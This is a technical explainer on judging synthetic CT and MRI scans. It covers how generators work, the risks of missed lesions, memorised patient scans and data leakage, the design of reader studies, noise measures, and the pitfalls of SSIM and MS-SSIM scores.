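# Reliability of synthetic CT and MRI scans: assessing fidelity, structural similarity and coverage

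## What synthetic CT and MRI scans are and how they are compared with real ones

A synthetic scan is a CT or MRI image that comes from a generative model instead of a scanner. The model is a neural network trained on hundreds or thousands of real scans until its output resembles them, and most of its images don't show any particular person's chest or brain. Researchers want synthetic scans because labelled real ones are hard to get. Kumarasinghe, Devindio and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Cardiac MRI Image Generation using Deep Generative Models*, attribute this to the hours expert clinicians spend outlining structures by hand, privacy rules that keep hospitals from pooling their data, and the rarity of some diseases. Synthetic scans are now plentiful. Van Puyvelde, Gulluk and colleagues (2026), in *CONFLUX*, released about 200,000 synthetic chest CTs along with the model that made them,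 and the Radiological Society of North America's catalogue entry *Brain Imaging Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* lists an open set of 100,000 synthetic brain MRIs. Hospitals and regulators still have to work out whether a given set is good enough to rely on.

### What a scan records

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer works out how strongly each small block of tissue absorbed them. The computer stores these values in a three-dimensional grid. Each cell of the grid is called a voxel, and each layer is called a slice. A chest CT of 512 × 512 × 256 voxels holds about 67 million numbers.

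Those numbers have a fixed physical meaning. The Hounsfield scale sets water at 0 and air at −1,000, and places every other material by its X-ray absorption μ:

$$\text{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}$$

On CT, healthy lung, which is mostly air, measures around −850 Hounsfield units (HU), fat about −100, and dense bone several hundred or more. A synthetic CT can therefore have measurable errors even if it looks realistic. For example, unclotted blood in a scan without contrast dye should measure roughly 40 HU, so a reading of 90 HU would be wrong.

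Unlike CT, MRI has no fixed scale for brightness. The scanner applies radio pulses to hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field and records the signal they return. The timing of the pulses, called the sequence, determines which tissues look bright, so scans of the same head can look very different. Fluid is dark on a T1-weighted scan and bright on a T2-weighted one. FLAIR resembles T2 but darkens the fluid, which makes damage near the fluid spaces easier to see. A T1 scan taken after an injection of gadolinium shows where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, as it does in many tumours. Doctors give gadolinium only when there is a clinical reason, so these scans are scarce. Yasinzai, Mito and Pedersen (2026), in *Wavelet-Fusion Diffusion Model for Multimodal Brain MRI Synthesis*, trained their generator on a pooled collection that includes 30,965 T1-weighted scans and 1,470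 with gadolinium.

Raw values also vary between scanners, even within one sequence, so a voxel value of 400 can't be interpreted by itself. Researchers therefore rescale each scan. Kumarasinghe and colleagues list the usual methods: mapping the values to a range of 0 to 1, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, or cutting off the most extreme few per cent of values before doing either.

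### How a generator makes a scan

The older method is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other (Ibrahim, Al Khalil and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI for Synthetic Data Across Multiple Medical Modalities*). A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator scores how likely each real or generated image is to be real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to better separate real from generated images and adjusting the generator so that its images score higher. GAN images tend to be sharp because the discriminator easily detects blur. They can lack variety, though, because a generator can earn high scores with a narrow range of convincing images. This failure is called mode collapse, and *FlowLet* (Danese, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) lists it and unstable training as the well-known weaknesses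 of GANs. In a milder form, mode dropping, some kinds of case in the real data never appear in the synthetic set.

Most recent generators use latent diffusion, which separates compression from generation. The system of Yasinzai and colleagues is a typical one for brain MRI.

The developers first train an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a volume of 192 × 224 × 160 voxels into a block of 4 × 48 × 56 × 40 numbers, a sixteenth as many, called the latent. Its decoder turns the latent back into a volume. Training penalises differences between the original and restored scans, both voxel by voxel and in the features that another, fixed network computes from them. A small discriminator, borrowed from the GAN, helps make the restored scans sharper. The developers then freeze the autoencoder.

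The second network learns to remove noise from latents. The training program takes the latent $z_0$ of a real scan, picks a step $t$ at random, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so $z_t$ is almost the clean latent at early steps and almost pure noise at late ones. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $z_t$ and $t$ by minimizing the squared error. To make a new scan, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step, which can take a thousand steps, and passes the resulting clean latent through the decoder. A variant called rectified flow, which CONFLUX also uses, connects noise and data by a straight line and trains the network to predict the direction of travel along it. Yasinzai and colleagues used it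 to generate realistic scans in 50 steps.

This recipe has two weak points. First, the second network cannot restore what the autoencoder loses. Van Puyvelde and colleagues measured this loss with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses a trained network to turn each image into a list of numbers and then measures how far apart two sets of images are. A lower score means the sets are closer. Real scans that had been encoded and decoded by their autoencoder scored 22.6 against other real scans, and fully generated scans scored 32.3, so much of the distance was there before any generation began. For this reason, FlowLet replaces the learned autoencoder with a fixed, reversible transform. Second, training rewards realism over many samples and, as Van Puyvelde and colleagues stress, never checks whether a particular volume shows the finding that the user asked for.

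Unconditional generation starts from random noise alone, so there is no matching real scan to compare the result with. Conditional generation adds an input, which users can use to request particular findings. *Knowledge-Guided 3D CT Generation* (Panaccione, Lomurno and Matteucci, 2026) sorted conditional CT methods by type of input. In 44% of them the input is geometric, usually a mask that labels each voxel by organ or lesion. Another 22% use text such as a radiology report, 6% use attributes such as age or sex, and the remaining 28% use another scan, mostly for translation.

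Translation means producing one kind of scan of a patient from another. If the patient has had both kinds, the synthetic scan can be compared with the real one voxel by voxel. A mask-conditioned scan has only a partial real counterpart. In *NodMAISI*, Tushar, Samei and colleagues (2025) gave their generator the organ and nodule masks of real patients to make a "digital twin" of each scan, in which the organs and nodules are meant to be in the same places but the texture can differ.

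Current generators of chest CT include MAISI-v2, NodMAISI (which builds on MAISI-v2), CONFLUX and *MedSyn2* (2026). Those for brain MRI include FlowLet, *WaveDiT* (2026), the model of Yasinzai and colleagues, and a model that NVIDIA released in March 2026 and describes in its *NV-Generate-MR-Brain Overview*.

### Four uses and how each can end in harm

The most common reason to generate scans is to enlarge a training set. A team with few labelled cases adds synthetic ones, and if a mask marking the nodule guides the generator, that mask also serves as the label. But the label is wrong if the generator leaves the nodule out. Tushar and colleagues ran an existing nodule detector on real scans and their synthetic "digital twins". One dataset had 43 real nodules smaller than 10 mm. The detector found all 43 in the real scans, 30 in the twins generated by NodMAISI and 2 in those generated by MAISI-v2.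 Example images show that MAISI-v2 had omitted some nodules or rendered them very faintly. A detector trained on such pairs would receive patches of ordinary lung labelled as nodules. It would learn least about small nodules, which screening is meant to catch early, and could therefore miss cancers.

Sharing synthetic scans in place of patients' scans can still compromise privacy, because a generator can reproduce a training image almost exactly, and anatomy is individual enough that a near-copy may identify the patient. In *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026) trained 27 lung CT generators on 800 scans. For the generator with the best FID, their copy detector flagged 380 of the 800 training scans as having a close match in the output. The detector would also flag about one in twenty unrelated scans, so a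 flag alone doesn't prove copying, but 380 is far more than the roughly 40 expected by chance.

A company or regulator might also test a medical device or algorithm on synthetic scans, which can make it look worse or better than it is. Both errors occurred in the NodMAISI experiment. On real scans from a Duke University screening programme, the nodule detector had an average sensitivity of 0.57, meaning it found 57% of the nodules, averaged over several limits on false alarms. Its average sensitivity was 0.20 on MAISI-v2's synthetic versions of the same scans and 0.63 on NodMAISI's. Testing only on the MAISI-v2 scans would lead someone to reject a useful detector, while testing only on the NodMAISI scans would lead them to overrate it slightly. A larger overestimate would bring into clinics a device that misses more disease than its test results indicated.

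The last use is to replace a scan that the patient did not have. *Brain MR Image Synthesis with 3D Multi-Contrast Self-Attention GAN* (2026) presents a model that makes three missing brain sequences from a single T2-weighted scan, and *Unified Multi-plane Autoregressive Diffusion for 3D Multi-contrast MRI Synthesis* (2026) says such work aims to shorten scanning. Other models turn the rough cone-beam CT taken on a radiotherapy machine into an image closer to a full CT, as in *CBCT-Based Synthetic CT Generation Using Conditional Flow Matching Model* (2026). This use can harm patients most directly, because the synthetic image itself informs their care, rather than being used to train an algorithm or produce a test report. If the generator smooths away a tumour, it goes unseen, and if it invents one, the patient may have a biopsy. In radiotherapy, planners convert Hounsfield units into tissue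 density to calculate the dose, so bone that appears too dark changes the calculated dose. NVIDIA's overview lists producing one MRI sequence from another as an intended use of its brain model, but also says that the model is "not a clinically validated medical device" and that nobody should use it for diagnosis.

Developers mostly defend their scans by showing that the images look sharp and real, score well on structural similarity, and together cover the variety of real patients. These results do not necessarily show that the scans are safe for a given use. An exact copy of a patient's scan is perfectly sharp and realistic and would do little damage in a training set, but it defeats the purpose of sharing synthetic data. A missing 6 mm nodule occupies a few hundred voxels out of millions, so it barely changes any score computed over the whole image. Safety therefore has to be judged for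 a specific use, and the scores interpreted with that use in mind. The scores also need to be computed properly, which happens less often than it should.

### Ground rules for any comparison

Every check compares synthetic scans with a reference set of real ones. Four rules decide whether the result means anything.

Scans should be divided into training and test sets by patient, not by slice, because neighbouring slices from one person are nearly identical and a random split puts some of them in both sets. Li and Oluwadare (2026) measured the effect in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, using a public set of 3,064 brain tumour slices from 233 patients. They trained four networks to identify the tumour type, once on a split by patient and once on a random split of slices, with the same number of images and mix of tumours. The random split raised balanced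 accuracy (the average of the success rates for the three tumour types) by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. It cut one network's error rate by more than two thirds, from 6.1% to 1.8%. The set contained no duplicate images, so different slices of the same people were enough to produce this gain.

Other measurements are much larger. Ivchenko (2026), in *CTSCAN*, trained a network to outline lung abnormalities on chest CT and scored its overlap with the reference outlines from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.67 when slices were mixed across the training and test sets to 0.21 when each patient was kept in a single set. The benchmark has only 89 cases, ten of them in the patient-level test set, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though a second type of network fell almost as far. According to *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026),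 Yağış and colleagues found accuracy inflated by 29% to 55% on four brain MRI datasets, and Wen and colleagues judged that more than half of the Alzheimer's studies they surveyed may have had leaks. Reusing a dataset can also spread the fault. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that 201 test images in a popular public brain tumour collection could be traced to their original patients, and that for 95.5% of these the training set held another slice from the same patient.

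These experiments all concern classifiers and outlining tools, but the same problem applies to generators. If the reference set includes slices from people whose other slices were used to train the generator, and the generator has memorised those people, its scans will look misleadingly close to the supposedly unseen real data.

The reference set should therefore come from patients whose scans were all kept out of the generator's training. Yasinzai and colleagues made sure that no subject appeared in both the training and test sets, in any sequence or on any visit. Van Puyvelde and colleagues held out 3,039 chest CTs from patients whose scans were not used to train the generator. This separation depends on accurate patient records. Li and Oluwadare could not check the 233 identifiers in their dataset because the original hospital files were not available, and 42 of the identifiers differed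 from another only by letters at the end.

Real and synthetic scans must also go through identical processing. Suppose one team cuts off CT values above 1,000 HU and another above 3,000 HU, and both then rescale the range from −1,000 HU upwards to run from 0 to 1. Water would be 0.5 in the first team's images and 0.25 in the second's, so any score comparing the two sets would show a huge difference even if all the scans were good. Resizing also distorts scores, but less visibly. To compare CONFLUX with two rival generators, Van Puyvelde and colleagues had to resample the rivals' scans to their own format, which they say inflated the rivals' FID. GenerateCT, a text-guided model, had an FID of 145.4 averaged over three viewing directions, and 70.2 in the direction least affected by resizing. CONFLUX still did better in that direction, with 24.7, but by a smaller margin.

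Processing real and synthetic scans identically can also hide faults. In *Diffusion Models for Neuroimaging Data Augmentation*, Mallardi, Calefato and colleagues (2025) shrank brain scans from 181 × 217 × 181 voxels to 84 × 128 × 84 to fit them into memory. A comparison at that size is fair, but it doesn't test any detail that the shrinking removed.

The last rule, which researchers skip most often in published work, is to compute the same score between two groups of real scans from different patients before interpreting any score for synthetic scans. This is called the real-real baseline. It is never perfect because real people differ, and a synthetic set cannot reasonably be expected to do better.

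In an invented example, a developer reports an FID of 3.0 between 100 synthetic chest CTs and 100 real ones from held-out patients. Hospital A treats a wide range of patients and uses several scanners. When its staff compare two separate, randomly drawn groups of 100 real patients, they get an FID of 2.8, and repeated draws give values from 2.5 to 3.2. By this measure, the synthetic scans are as close to the real ones as two groups of real patients are to each other. Hospital B screens healthy smokers on one machine with one protocol, and the FID between its real groups is only 0.3 to 0.5. There, 3.0 is at least six times the baseline, so the synthetic scans clearly differ from the real ones. If the developer had instead reported 1.2 to hospital A, the score would be lower than in any of its comparisons between real groups, which should prompt a search for copied scans or for reference patients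 who were accidentally included in the training data.

An FID score is hard to interpret without knowing which network turned the images into numbers and how real scans score against other real scans. Yasinzai and colleagues report an FID of 0.004 for their brain scans and Van Puyvelde and colleagues report 32.3 for their chest scans, but these scores don't show which generator is better because the two teams used different networks. Mallardi and colleagues report 19.39 without a real-real value, so readers can't tell whether that is good. They do give a real-real value for MS-SSIM, which rates how alike two images are, with 1 meaning identical. Averaged over pairs within one set, it measures how much the set's images resemble each other. Their synthetic brain scans scored 0.58 and the real ones 0.74, while CONFLUX's synthetic chest scans scored 0.51 and the real ones 0.41. Although the two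 synthetic scores are close, the synthetic brain scans were less alike than the real ones and the synthetic chest scans were more alike than the real ones.

The choice of real scans for the baseline also matters. Tushar and colleagues compared six real chest CT datasets with one another, got FIDs from 0.75 to 5.13, and concluded that NodMAISI's scans fell within the range of real variation for all six. But the top of that range is a generous standard, because it comes from comparing a lung cancer screening population with patients about to be treated for lung cancer. NodMAISI's twins of scans from LNDbv4, one of the two datasets in that comparison, had an FID of 2.99 against the originals. Four of the five other real datasets, from other hospitals and with other patients, were closer to the originals than that. For the IMD-CT dataset, all five were closer than the twins.

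A stricter baseline repeatedly draws patients from the same source as the reference set, in groups of the same size. Seyfarth and colleagues did this when testing the metrics themselves, drawing 20 times from one pool of lung CTs. They counted a change in a score only if it was larger than nearly all of the fluctuation between undamaged sets of real scans.

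## Judging sharpness and realism

Developers who call their scans sharp are usually describing how the images look on a screen. Four measurable properties affect that impression: spatial resolution, noise level, noise texture, and the contrast of faint structures. A generator can match real scans on some of these but not others, so an evaluator should measure them separately.

### The measurable parts of sharpness

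Spatial resolution is the size of the smallest detail that a scan can show apart from its neighbours. Physicists measure it by scanning a test object with a known edge. A generator can't scan a test object, so an evaluator has to use an edge in the anatomy, such as the boundary between skin and air. The width of the edge is the distance over which voxel values, along a line across the boundary, go from 10% to 90% of their total change. Synthetic edges can be too narrow or too wide, so their widths should match those in the reference set.

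Noise is the random grain that every scanner adds. Its level is the standard deviation of the voxel values in a patch of uniform tissue, such as the liver. On MRI, where brightness has no fixed scale, the standard deviation is meaningful only relative to the patch's average.

Two patches can have the same amount of noise and still look different, because the grain in one is fine and in the other blotchy. The noise power spectrum captures this. In *Unpaired Deep Learning Synthesis of Photon-Counting CT Material Basis Maps* (2026), researchers took 50 liver slices from each set of scans, cut a square of 60 × 60 pixels from the same place in each, subtracted the square's average, and computed

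$$\text{NPS}(f_x, f_y) = \frac{1}{N_x N_y}\left|\mathcal{F}\{I(x,y)-\bar I\}\right|^2$$

Here $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the sides of the square in pixels, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Low frequencies correspond to broad blotches and high frequencies to fine grain, up to 0.5 cycles per pixel, the finest pattern that a pixel grid can hold. The average of the spectrum over all frequencies equals the variance of the noise. In an invented example, two synthetic livers both have a standard deviation of 12 HU. In the first, neighbouring pixels vary independently, so the power is about 144 at every frequency. In the second, all the power lies below 0.25 cycles per pixel in both directions. That is a quarter of the frequencies, so the power there averages 576. The second liver therefore lacks the fine grain of the first, even though their standard deviations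 are equal.

If a matching real scan exists, the evaluator can subtract it from the synthetic scan and compute the frequency spectrum of the difference. *Generative Drifting for Conditional Medical Image Generation* (2026) does this for CT made from MRI. Power at low frequencies points to whole regions with the wrong brightness, and power at high frequencies points to lost or invented detail. If there is no matching scan, the evaluator can use a score from *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026), which compares an image's fine-scale energy with the amount typical of real images. The score is near 1 for a typical image and near 0 for one with far too little or far too much fine detail.

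How clearly a faint structure stands out depends on the noise around it. The contrast-to-noise ratio is the difference between the average values of a lesion and its surroundings, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In another invented example, a liver tumour measures 90 HU in liver tissue of 110 HU, with noise of 10 HU, which gives a ratio of 2. A synthetic scan with the same tissue values but noise of only 5 HU has a ratio of 4. The synthetic scan looks better, and a tumour detector tested on it will seem better than it is.

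### Lost and invented detail

An autoencoder cannot store all of a scan's grain in its latent. If its training only penalises voxel errors, it learns to fill voxels it cannot reproduce with a middle value among the plausible ones, which makes the result smooth. Adding a discriminator brings back realistic-looking grain and fine edges, but it does not check whether they match the patient.

In *Continuous 3-D Latent Diffusion for Medical Image Generation and Reconstruction*, Mellak, De Paepe and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on head MRI. They compared their own autoencoder, trained without a discriminator, with MAISI's, which was trained with one. Scans restored by their autoencoder were closer to the originals voxel by voxel, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic measure of voxel error, where higher is better) of 33.8 decibels against 31.8. They also had a smaller error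 in fine detail, at 0.13 against 0.21. But MAISI's scans had more convincing texture, with a much better FID of 0.40 against 3.28.

A scan can look sharper because it has lost grain. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation VAEs for 3D CT Reconstruction, Augmentation, and Generation*, passed CT scans through autoencoders trained only on ordinary photographs and videos. The output lacked much of the original grain, but the borders of organs and tumours stayed in place and looked cleaner. This smoothing can be harmless, and networks trained on the smoothed scans often outlined tumours at least as well as networks trained on real ones. Smoothing is riskier for faint lesions. Kannan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models*, say that latent diffusion often over-smooths ground-glass nodules, which are hazy patches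 in the lung that can be early cancers. Their generator therefore also receives the range of Hounsfield values that the nodule should contain.

Edges can also be too crisp. Ferreira, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy*, found that tumours in their synthetic head and neck CTs had clearer borders than real tumours, and that their texture was too smooth. A network trained on these scans came to rely on the borders. On real scans, its outlines overlapped the reference outlines by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a network trained on real scans.

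### Running a reader study

The usual test of realism is a reader study, or visual Turing test, in which specialists try to tell synthetic scans from real ones. Such a study needs to report scores. Neuroradiologists from one of the team's own institutions reviewed some of Mallardi and colleagues' synthetic brain scans and approved of the anatomy, but they gave no scores that others could check.

Ferreira and colleagues asked five experienced radiologists to rate 100 real and 100 synthetic CT slices from 1 (completely realistic) to 10 (completely unrealistic), without telling them how many of each there were. The radiologists then rated 100 real and 100 synthetic whole scans, which they could open in any viewer. A rating of 5 or below counted as "real". The radiologists separated real from synthetic much more accurately with whole scans, so a study that used only slices would have overstated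 the generator's realism. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement), rose from 0.30 on slices to 0.78 on whole scans. They named low contrast, poorly visible blood vessels and mismatched anatomy as signs that a scan was synthetic.

Kannan and colleagues got the opposite result. One radiologist judged 50 real and 50 synthetic lung nodules and was right 66% of the time when shown only the cropped nodules, but 56% of the time when shown the whole lung. They think this shows that their generator puts nodules in plausible places. But the rest of each scan came from a real patient, so the surrounding lung contained few clues. The drop may also be due to chance, since a gap of that size would arise about one time in seven if the radiologist were equally good at both tasks. In general, readers should see everything the generator made, at full size.

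Even when labels are hidden, file headers, image dimensions and brightness ranges can reveal where a scan came from, so blinding also requires processing all scans identically and showing them in random order. Asking whether a scan is real can also bias the answers, because people who know that some images are fake look for faults. In *SurgRFO* (2026), a study of synthetic chest X-rays, radiologists first rated image quality without being told where the images came from, then labelled each one real or synthetic and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

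Real-or-fake choices are easy to test against chance, while ratings show how far from real an image seems. *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, by Woodland, Castelo and colleagues, reports both. For each generator, five specialists judged whether ten real and ten generated images were real and rated their realism from 1 to 3. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether readers tend to answer "real" when in doubt, since a reader who calls everything real scores 50% on a balanced set. Woodland and colleagues therefore propose comparing how often readers call generated images real with how often they call real images real. For one generator of liver CT slices, these rates were 20% and 66%, so the specialists could clearly tell the difference. The printed p-value of 0.42 suggests that they could not, but five readers cannot produce such a value from a gap of 46 percentage points.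 The printed p-values seem to compare the two error rates with each other instead, so the percentages are the better guide.

The number of judgements matters as much as the score. With 20 images, a reader must get at least 15 right for the chance of doing so by guessing to fall below 5%. A reader who can identify 70% of images would reach 15 only about four times in ten. A study needs about 190 independent judgements for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing, and nearly 800 if the true accuracy is 55%. Judgements by several readers of the same scans provide less information than the same number of judgements of different scans, because readers tend to be fooled by the same ones.

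Three more studies show how much the number matters. In *MATS* (2026), four radiologists each judged 40 abdominal CT volumes, half with synthetic pancreatic tumours. In *Lung-DDPM+* (2025), one radiologist saw 61 pairs of chest CTs, each made up of a real scan and a synthetic one built from the same nodule outline, and had to identify the synthetic scan. In *CAFusion* (2025), two radiologists each judged 385 real and synthetic lymph nodes from around the rectum. The last column of the table gives the result of a plain binomial test on the published scores.

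| Study | Readers | Judgements per reader | Correct | Probability of a score at least this far from 50% by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues, cropped nodules | 1 | 100 | 66% | 0.002 |
| Kannan and colleagues, whole scans | 1 | 100 | 56% | 0.27 |
| *Lung-DDPM+* | 1 | 61 pairs | 64% | 0.04 |
| *MATS* | 4 | 40 | 56% | 0.13 |
| *CAFusion* | 2 | 385 | 58% and 61% | 0.003 and below 0.001 |

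*MATS* gives a probability of 0.21 instead of 0.13 and concludes that the readers did not reliably separate real from synthetic, but its data are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 49% to 64%. The lymph node readers scored only slightly higher, but they judged so many cases that their results are very unlikely to come from guessing. A failure to beat chance in a small study is therefore weak evidence that readers cannot tell real scans from synthetic ones. A developer who wants to show this should choose a range beforehand, such as 45% to 55%, and collect enough judgements for the whole margin of error to fit inside it. That takes nearly 400 independent judgements even if the readers score exactly 50%.

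If readers in a well-run study score 50%, they found no usable clue with the display and time they had, but other readers might find one. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists individually recognised 86% of real chest X-rays and 74% of synthetic ones, and when they voted together their accuracy rose to 96.7%. Software can also detect differences that people miss, and a downstream network may rely on a texture that no radiologist notices. An average score can hide bad cases too. In *FreeTumor* (2025), 28 of 45 synthetic CT tumours each passed as real with more than half of the 13 radiologists, but the other 17 did not.

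A score of 50% also does not show that a scan is medically correct, because a translated scan may look entirely real and still show the wrong findings for that patient. A more useful test for translation is to have radiologists describe the real and synthetic scans separately and compare their answers. Four radiologists did this for 40 cases of synthetic contrast-enhanced tumour MRI in *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026). Their descriptions of the real and synthetic scans agreed 69.8% of the time on average, and more experienced readers deviated less. The natural baseline for this figure is how often the same radiologists agree with themselves when they read one real scan twice.

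### Experiments with known statistics

With real patients, nobody knows the true distribution of anatomy that a generator should reproduce. Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks* by training a GAN on simulated images, whose statistics they could control. They used textures resembling mammograms, ultrasound speckle, and slices through digital breasts, with at least 100,000 training images of each type.

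The GAN's images looked realistic, apart from some broken ligaments in the breasts. They had good FID scores, and their overall distribution of brightness and the typical similarity between pixels at a given distance matched those in the simulation. Kelkar and colleagues found errors when they measured each image separately. The simulated breasts fell into four types according to their ratio of fat to glandular tissue, which affects cancer risk and how well screening works. The GAN left out or distorted several types. During training, FID settled while the error in this ratio kept fluctuating.

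Pooled statistics can miss such a failure because they combine values across images. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 real breasts, half are 80% fat and half are 20% fat. A generator that makes 1,000 breasts of 50% fat would match the set's total fat and overall brightness distribution, but none of its breasts would resemble a real one. Kelkar and colleagues saw something similar in ultrasound. A GAN trained on an equal mix of two speckle types produced too many images that lay between the two. When one type made up only 5% of the training images, the GAN did not reproduce it.

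The American Association of Physicists in Medicine used the same approach for a public competition in 2023, which Deshpande, Kelkar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling*. Entrants trained their models on about 108,000 simulated breast slices and submitted 10,000 generated images. The organisers first excluded entries with an FID above 30 or with copied images, which left nine of the 12 entrants. They then ranked these on more than 3,000 measurements of texture, shape and brightness, and the ranking had little relation to the FID order. The winner, a latent diffusion model, came first on shape but eighth of nine on texture, so a different model could have won if the images had been intended for a different use.

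All nine entries had faults in the ligaments, and the winner's broke off abruptly. In the second- and third-placed entries, a tissue pattern had rounded points where it should have had jagged ones. Deshpande and colleagues note that someone scrolling through small images could easily miss this. The images were two-dimensional simulations of breasts, so the results don't show how often current CT and MRI generators make such errors. The organisers also advise against reusing their list of measurements for other anatomy, since many suit only the structures in these images. Evaluators of chest CT would need to choose their own, such as the number and width of vessels.

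### What readers miss one scan at a time

Two of the nine ranked entries drew nearly the same ligaments in image after image. Any one of those images could pass inspection, but the organisers revealed the repetition by adding ten images together. The ligaments fell in different places in the real images, while the same pattern showed through in a faulty entry.

Missing types of case are hard to notice for the same reason. Suppose one in twenty real patients has emphysema, but a generator never produces it. A radiologist who reviews 100 of its scans may find every one believable, and judging scans individually cannot reveal that emphysema is missing. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) evaluated a brain MRI generator whose images were individually plausible but covered only 38% of the variety in the real set.

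Copies of training scans are even harder to detect in a reader study, because the readers have not seen the training scans and cannot recognise a patient from them. If a generator only reproduced its training scans, readers would classify about 50% of images correctly, which is no better than guessing.

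## Structural similarity scores: SSIM and MS-SSIM

Reader studies take up specialists' time, so most developers also report scores that a program can compute from the voxels. The most common is the structural similarity index, SSIM. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation* (Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of medical image translation in which 84% of the studies that synthesised MRI reported it. Wang, Bovik and colleagues published SSIM in 2004 for ordinary photographs, where it was typically used to measure damage from compression. In that setting the undamaged photograph is available for comparison, and its brightness values run from 0 to 255. A synthetic scan may have no real counterpart, and its values may span thousands of Hounsfield units on CT or have no fixed range on MRI.

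Developers use SSIM and its multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, for two purposes. In translation, they compare a synthetic scan with the real scan of the same patient, and a higher score is better. In unconditional generation no such real scan exists, so they compare the synthetic scans with one another to measure variety, and a higher score is worse because it indicates less variety.

### What SSIM measures

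A program that computes SSIM moves a small window across both images and compares the contents. SynthRAD2023 and SynthRAD2025, two international competitions in making synthetic CT for radiotherapy, used a cube of 7 × 7 × 7 voxels. Other programs use a window 11 voxels wide and give the central voxels more weight. For each window the program works out the average value $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ in each image, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is large when the same voxels are bright in both. It then makes three comparisons:

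$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\qquad c=\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\qquad s=\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

The term $l$ compares average brightness, $c$ compares the amount of variation, and $s$ measures whether the variation follows the same pattern. The usual choice of $C_3$ is half of $C_2$, and the product of the three terms then simplifies to

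$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

Identical windows score 1. Unrelated patterns score close to 0 if they are strong enough to outweigh the constants, and reversed patterns can score below 0. The SSIM of a whole scan is the average over its windows.

The constants keep the fractions stable where a window is almost black or almost flat. They are normally $C_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the data range, the difference between the highest and lowest values the images can take. For images scaled from 0 to 1, $C_1$ is 0.0001 and $C_2$ is 0.0009.

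Suppose a generator makes every voxel 0.1 too bright on that scale. The pattern and amount of variation stay the same, so only $l$ changes. The score is 0.6001/0.6101, or 0.98, where the real average is 0.5. It falls to 0.0151/0.0251, or 0.60, where the real average is 0.05, and to 0.01 in empty background, where the real average is 0. The same error therefore lowers the score much more in dark regions than in bright ones.

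On CT this makes SSIM a poor check on Hounsfield values. The SynthRAD organisers clipped values to between −1,024 and 3,000 HU, then added 1,024 so that none were negative. With those settings, blood that measures 90 HU instead of 40 lowers the brightness term by 0.001. The same 50 HU error in healthy lung lowers it by 0.03.

The data range, $L$, can affect the score as much as the images do. In an invented example, the texture in a patch of real liver has a standard deviation of 20 HU, and the synthetic version has the right average but no texture. If $L$ is 2,000 HU, $C_2$ is 3,600 and the score is 3,600/(400 + 3,600), or 0.90, despite the missing texture. The score rises to 0.97 with SynthRAD's range of 4,024 HU and falls to 0.26 with a range of 400 HU, which radiologists often use to view soft tissue. Dohmen and colleagues describe a proposal by other researchers to cut both constants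 to 0.00000001 for images scaled from 0 to 1. If the 2,000 HU range were scaled this way, the synthetic liver would score 0.0001.

Software often sets $L$ without the user noticing. Dohmen and colleagues found that scikit-image, a widely used package, assumed by default that decimal images run from −1 to 1 and set $L$ to 2, while torchmetrics took the range from the two images. For scans scaled from 0 to 1, the scikit-image default makes the constants four times too large, and the flat liver scores 0.97. The researchers recommend taking $L$ from at least both images, and preferably from the whole dataset. A published SSIM value is almost impossible to interpret without its data range.

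### Adding coarser scales

SSIM with a small window covers only fine detail. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik presented a multi-scale version in 2003, in which the program compares the images at full resolution, blurs them slightly, halves their size and compares them again. With five scales, a voxel at the coarsest scale stands for a block 16 voxels wide. The program combines the results as

$$\text{MS-SSIM}=l_M^{\alpha_M}\prod_{j=1}^{M}c_j^{\beta_j}s_j^{\gamma_j}$$

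where $j$ counts the scales and $M$ is the coarsest. Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues (2026), in *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy*, the report on SynthRAD2025, give the standard exponents from finest to coarsest: 0.0448, 0.2856, 0.3001, 0.2363 and 0.1333.

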